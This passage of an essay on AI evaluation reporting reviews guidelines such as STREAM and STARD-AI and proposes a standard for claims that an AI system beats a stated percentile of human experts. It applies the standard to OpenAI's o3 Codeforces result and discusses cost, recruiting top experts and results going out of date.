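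In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared three safety reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM standard, which did not exist when the companies wrote them. Of the 23 applicable criteria, 16 were met, fully or in part, by at least one report. No report met the other seven.

Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not how it compared with human experts. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores for the same six tests and found that Gemini was ahead on three and roughly level on the others. The comparison with experts is important in a report about whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

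The added scores also show why a report should state how the humans' test differed from the AI's. On the virology test, the experts had to identify every correct answer to a question, while Gemini had to pick only one. OpenAI's o3 scored 59% when it had to pick one answer to each question, and 44% on a slightly different set of questions when it had to find them all. The experts' 22% came from the harder format, so comparing it with 59% would exaggerate o3's lead by about 15 points.

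*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) added 18 new or modified items to an older guideline for medical tests. More than 240 people helped to agree on them. The full list appears in *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, a copy that one research team filled in for its own study. Researchers have to list their exclusion criteria in the order they applied them and draw a diagram of how participants moved through the study. They also have to report whether they chose their cut-offs in advance and whether the disease is as common in their data as it would be among real patients.

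These items would help readers of almost any reader study. However, "participants" here means patients, and none of the items covers how many doctors the AI system was compared with or how the researchers chose them. A checklist can't make anyone plan a study properly, though it makes the gaps easier to see. The team that filled in this copy gave page references for most items but left the ones on sample size and registration blank.

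Two newer proposals fill other gaps. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes questions about how researchers chose the number of runs, which analyses they planned beforehand and how they handled optional stopping. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, propose VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist for recording exactly which model researchers tested and with what settings.

### A proposed standard for percentiles

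These guidelines mostly concern tests with fixed questions or cases. Claims about games also depend on opponents and ratings. The standard in this table is a proposal that combines the existing guidance with items for games:

| Item | What to report | Closest existing guidance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reference population | The number of people at the start, and the number that each participant filter removed | Sounderajah and colleagues |
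| Recruitment | Where the people came from, their qualifications and their incentives | *STREAM (ChemBio)* |
| Opponents | Their strength, the results at each level, whether they knew they were playing a machine, and whether they could play again | None of the above |
| Amount of evidence | The numbers of games and people, how the developer chose them, and a 95% confidence interval | *STREAM (ChemBio)*, *Evaluation Cards* |
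| Rating | The site, format, date and method, and the list of human ratings behind the percentile | None of the above |
| Conditions | Each side's time, information, tools and attempts, and the system's computing power or cost | Kang and colleagues, *STREAM (ChemBio)* |
| Runs | All the runs the developer made, with the average and the best result | *STREAM (ChemBio)*, *Evaluation Cards* |
| System | The exact version, its settings and the date of the test | Gringras and Salahshoor |

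Head counts are useful because they let readers redo the calculation. Suppose researchers invite 60 doctors to a reader study, 40 start and 36 finish. The AI system beats 30 of the 36, or 83%. If the report adds that 24 of the 36 were specialists and that the system beat 18 of them, readers can calculate that it beat 75% of specialists.

They can also check how much the missing doctors might change the result. If the four who dropped out would all have beaten the system, the share of doctors it beat falls to 30 of 40, or 75%. If they would all have lost, it rises to 85%. Counting everyone the researchers invited, the share could be anywhere from 50% to 90%. The extremes are unlikely, but a reader who sees only "83% of doctors" can't tell how wide the range is.

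Publishing each participant's result, without names, is better still. Meta did this for Cicero, so anyone can check whether leaving out the people who played once made much difference.

Most of these details can go in a table or an appendix. The headline claim needs only one sentence:

> In *month and year*, *system and version* did better than *X*% (95% interval *Y*% to *Z*%) of *number and kind of people*, over *number of games, contests or cases*, with *time, tools and attempts on each side*.

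The sentence can be shorter if the claim is only about the people in the test, because it needs no interval for sampling error. For example, one could write, "In 40 online blitz games in 2022, Cicero had a higher average score than 42 of the 45 people who played against it more than once." This is as easy to understand as "the top 10%" and gives the reader much more information.

If a newspaper has room for only one qualification, it should usually state what kind of people the AI system was compared with. Changing the comparison group alone moved GPT-4's bar exam result from about the 90th percentile to slightly below the 50th.

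### The standard applied to o3

The report on o3, *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, contains enough information for most of the template:

> In simulations of 12 Codeforces contests from December 2023 to August 2024, an early version of o3 earned an estimated rating higher than those of 99.8% of the site's active participants. It had ten submissions per problem, selected from 1,162 programs, and its scores were based on human solving times. The interval for the percentage, the number of active participants and the computing power used were not given.

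Recruitment and opponents don't apply here, because o3 didn't play against anyone. For the other items, OpenAI's paper reports some details and omits others:

| Item | What the paper reports | What it omits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reference population | Active participants on the Codeforces leaderboard | How many there were, and what counted as active |
| Amount of evidence | 12 contests, and the reason for leaving out another | A confidence interval for the rating or the percentile |
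| Rating | The method, and o3's score in each contest | The date of the leaderboard |
| Conditions | The numbers of programs and submissions, and the treatment of time | Computing power and cost |
| Runs | The use of separate problems to check progress during training | How many times OpenAI ran the 12 contests, and with how many versions of o3 |
| System | An early version of o3 | The date of the test |

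Outside information can fill some of the gaps. 123gjweq2's count of 89,352 active users gives an approximate size for the group, though OpenAI may have defined "active" differently. If o3's true rating was between 2500 and 2950, which seems plausible given the variation in other models' results, o3 beat very roughly 99.5% to 99.9% of those users.

This range covers anywhere from fewer than a hundred people ahead of o3 to several hundred, although it looks narrow as a percentile. When a percentile is this close to 100, the number of people ahead is more informative than the percentage, and a developer should report both. OpenAI estimates that o3 would be among the top 200 but doesn't give an interval.

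The missing number of runs is less worrying because OpenAI checked o3's progress during training mainly on easier Division 2 problems, and put together the Division 1 test only after those results were very strong. OpenAI is therefore less likely to have chosen the version of o3 that happened to do best on the 12 contests.

The paper also includes a comparison that doesn't depend on the rating formula. The best human contestants solved more than 85% of the problems in the contests they entered, while o3 solved 73 of 102, or 72%. The paper gives a much better description of o3's performance than of the people o3 was compared with.

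### Is this too expensive?

Testing experts can cost a lot. The researchers who tested the poker program Pluribus divided $50,000 among 13 professionals. Showing directly that a system beats 99.8% of such players would take about 1,840 of them. At the same rate per person, that would cost about $7 million, so such a test is unlikely to happen.

But the proposed standard doesn't require any particular number of people. It requires developers to report how many they used, which costs nothing. The same is true of most other items. A developer already knows, or can easily look up:

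- which people it counted and which it left out
- how it recruited them and what it paid them
- how much time and which tools each side had
- how many attempts and runs the system made
- which version it tested, and when

STREAM reports that sample answers to its own criteria often needed only a few sentences. Reed and colleagues note that developers could make some of the improvements just by summarising details from a benchmark's original paper. A simple confidence interval takes a few minutes to calculate.

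Some developers may have reasons to keep a detail private, such as how much computing power they used. STREAM proposes giving sensitive information to an independent organisation that confirms this in the published report. For computing power, an upper limit or an approximate price would also be enough for most readers.

Larger samples, repeated runs and rematches do cost money. A developer that can't afford them can still publish a useful result by making a smaller claim. For example, a developer that tested its model against five experts can report that the model beat all five, without claiming that it would beat a certain percentage of experts in general.

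Romero and colleagues suggest a way to avoid recruiting new people at all. They take published results from school and reasoning tests and ask a language model to estimate the share p of the world's population that would answer each question correctly. They then convert this share into a difficulty level:

level = −log_B(p)

If B is 10, a question that one person in 100 could answer is at level 2, and one that one person in 1,000 could answer is at level 3. Romero and colleagues estimate a separate B for each ability. With a scale like this, a developer can see which levels a model reaches and how few people reach them.

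The method takes little effort and makes the reference population explicit, but it depends on the language model's estimates. Romero and colleagues tested these estimates by using one subgroup's results to predict the results of everyone who took a test, and the best version made only small errors. But nobody has given these tests to a representative sample of the whole world, so there is no direct way to check the final estimates. For now, the scale seems better suited to rough comparisons between abilities than to a claim such as "beats 94% of people".

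### What if the best people won't take part?

The best people in a field are hard to recruit because they are few and busy, and they may have little to gain from a public loss to a machine. Increasing the size of an ordinary sample doesn't solve this. A random sample of 1,000 adults has only about a 1% chance of including anyone with a talent found in one person in 100,000. Burnell and colleagues advise further scrutiny even when a system reaches the 99th percentile on every ability they propose to test, because no practical sample is likely to cover the full range of human ability.

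A developer can sometimes test a system where the best people already compete. At the AtCoder finals and the informatics olympiad, developers could compare their systems with elite contestants who were there to win, whether or not an AI system took part. For games, a rating on a site where strong players compete regularly allows a similar comparison.

Many fields, such as mammogram reading, have no world championship. In those fields, the developer should make no claim about the best people. "Better than most of the 29 specialists who took part" is still a good result, even if more famous specialists declined.

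### Results that are out of date within months

By the time researchers have recruited people, run a study and published it, the AI system they tested may be obsolete. Gringras and Salahshoor examined more than 18,000 papers that evaluated language models and found that many make this problem worse. Only 18.4% of the full texts gave the date of the test, and about half of the abstracts stated conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the particular models.

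The median paper had also tested a model well behind the best one available at the time. On the index that Gringras and Salahshoor used, the gap was about 1.3 times as large as the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the much newer Claude Opus 4.5. Among the 746 papers that stated their test date and used a model on the index, the gap was about a third as large. Researchers who report dates may also tend to use better models, or the estimated dates for the other papers may be inaccurate.

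A report should include the date of the result and the model's version number, which are easy to add and help readers judge whether an old result is still useful. If a model beat most experts in 2024, that remains evidence that an AI system can do so under those conditions, though newer systems may do it by a larger margin. A loss to most experts in 2024, however, is very weak evidence of how the models of late 2026 would perform.

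Human baselines usually stay useful for longer than model scores, because people's abilities change more slowly. If researchers record the questions, time limits and tools, they can compare each new model with the same human scores, which spreads the cost of recruiting experts over many comparisons. This works only if the questions stay out of the models' training data.

The human scores need a date as well, because old baselines eventually become misleading, especially where people's tools have changed. For example, the performance of programmers who worked without AI in 2023 is a poor guide to what programmers can do at the end of 2026.

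### When to leave out the percentile

A rank or a count is sometimes clearer than a percentage. DeepNash's third place on the Stratego site Gravon is easier to interpret than the percentage of the site's players it outranked would be. When a study includes only a handful of people, "four of five" is better than "80%", which suggests more precision than the study has.

When a system beats everyone, a percentile also doesn't show whether the win was narrow or overwhelming, so developers should report the scores and, if possible, the results of repeated runs. NVIDIA did both for its olympiad system, which makes that result much more useful than "the 100th percentile" would have been.

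A developer can't calculate a percentile from a panel baseline, such as ARC-AGI-2's 100%. That requires individuals' scores, and without them the developer should describe the result as a comparison with a panel.

Even an accurate percentile is often the wrong measure for deciding whether to use a system. A hospital needs to know how many more cancers its radiologists would find with an AI system and how many more healthy women they would recall. Burnell and colleagues say similarly that their own tests are no substitute for testing a system on the work it will do.

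Comparisons with people are also of little use on some tasks. STREAM allows developers to omit a human baseline when the task is trivially easy for people, or when weaker models have already scored far above experts. Chess is an example of the second case, since nearly all strong chess programs would beat any human opponent. To show that a new program is an improvement, its developer should test it against other strong programs.

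STREAM also mentions a risk in comparing models only with one another. If each new model is only slightly better than the last, every report can describe a modest improvement while the series moves far beyond human experts. When the ability could be dangerous, developers should therefore keep reporting the experts' score even after models have passed it.
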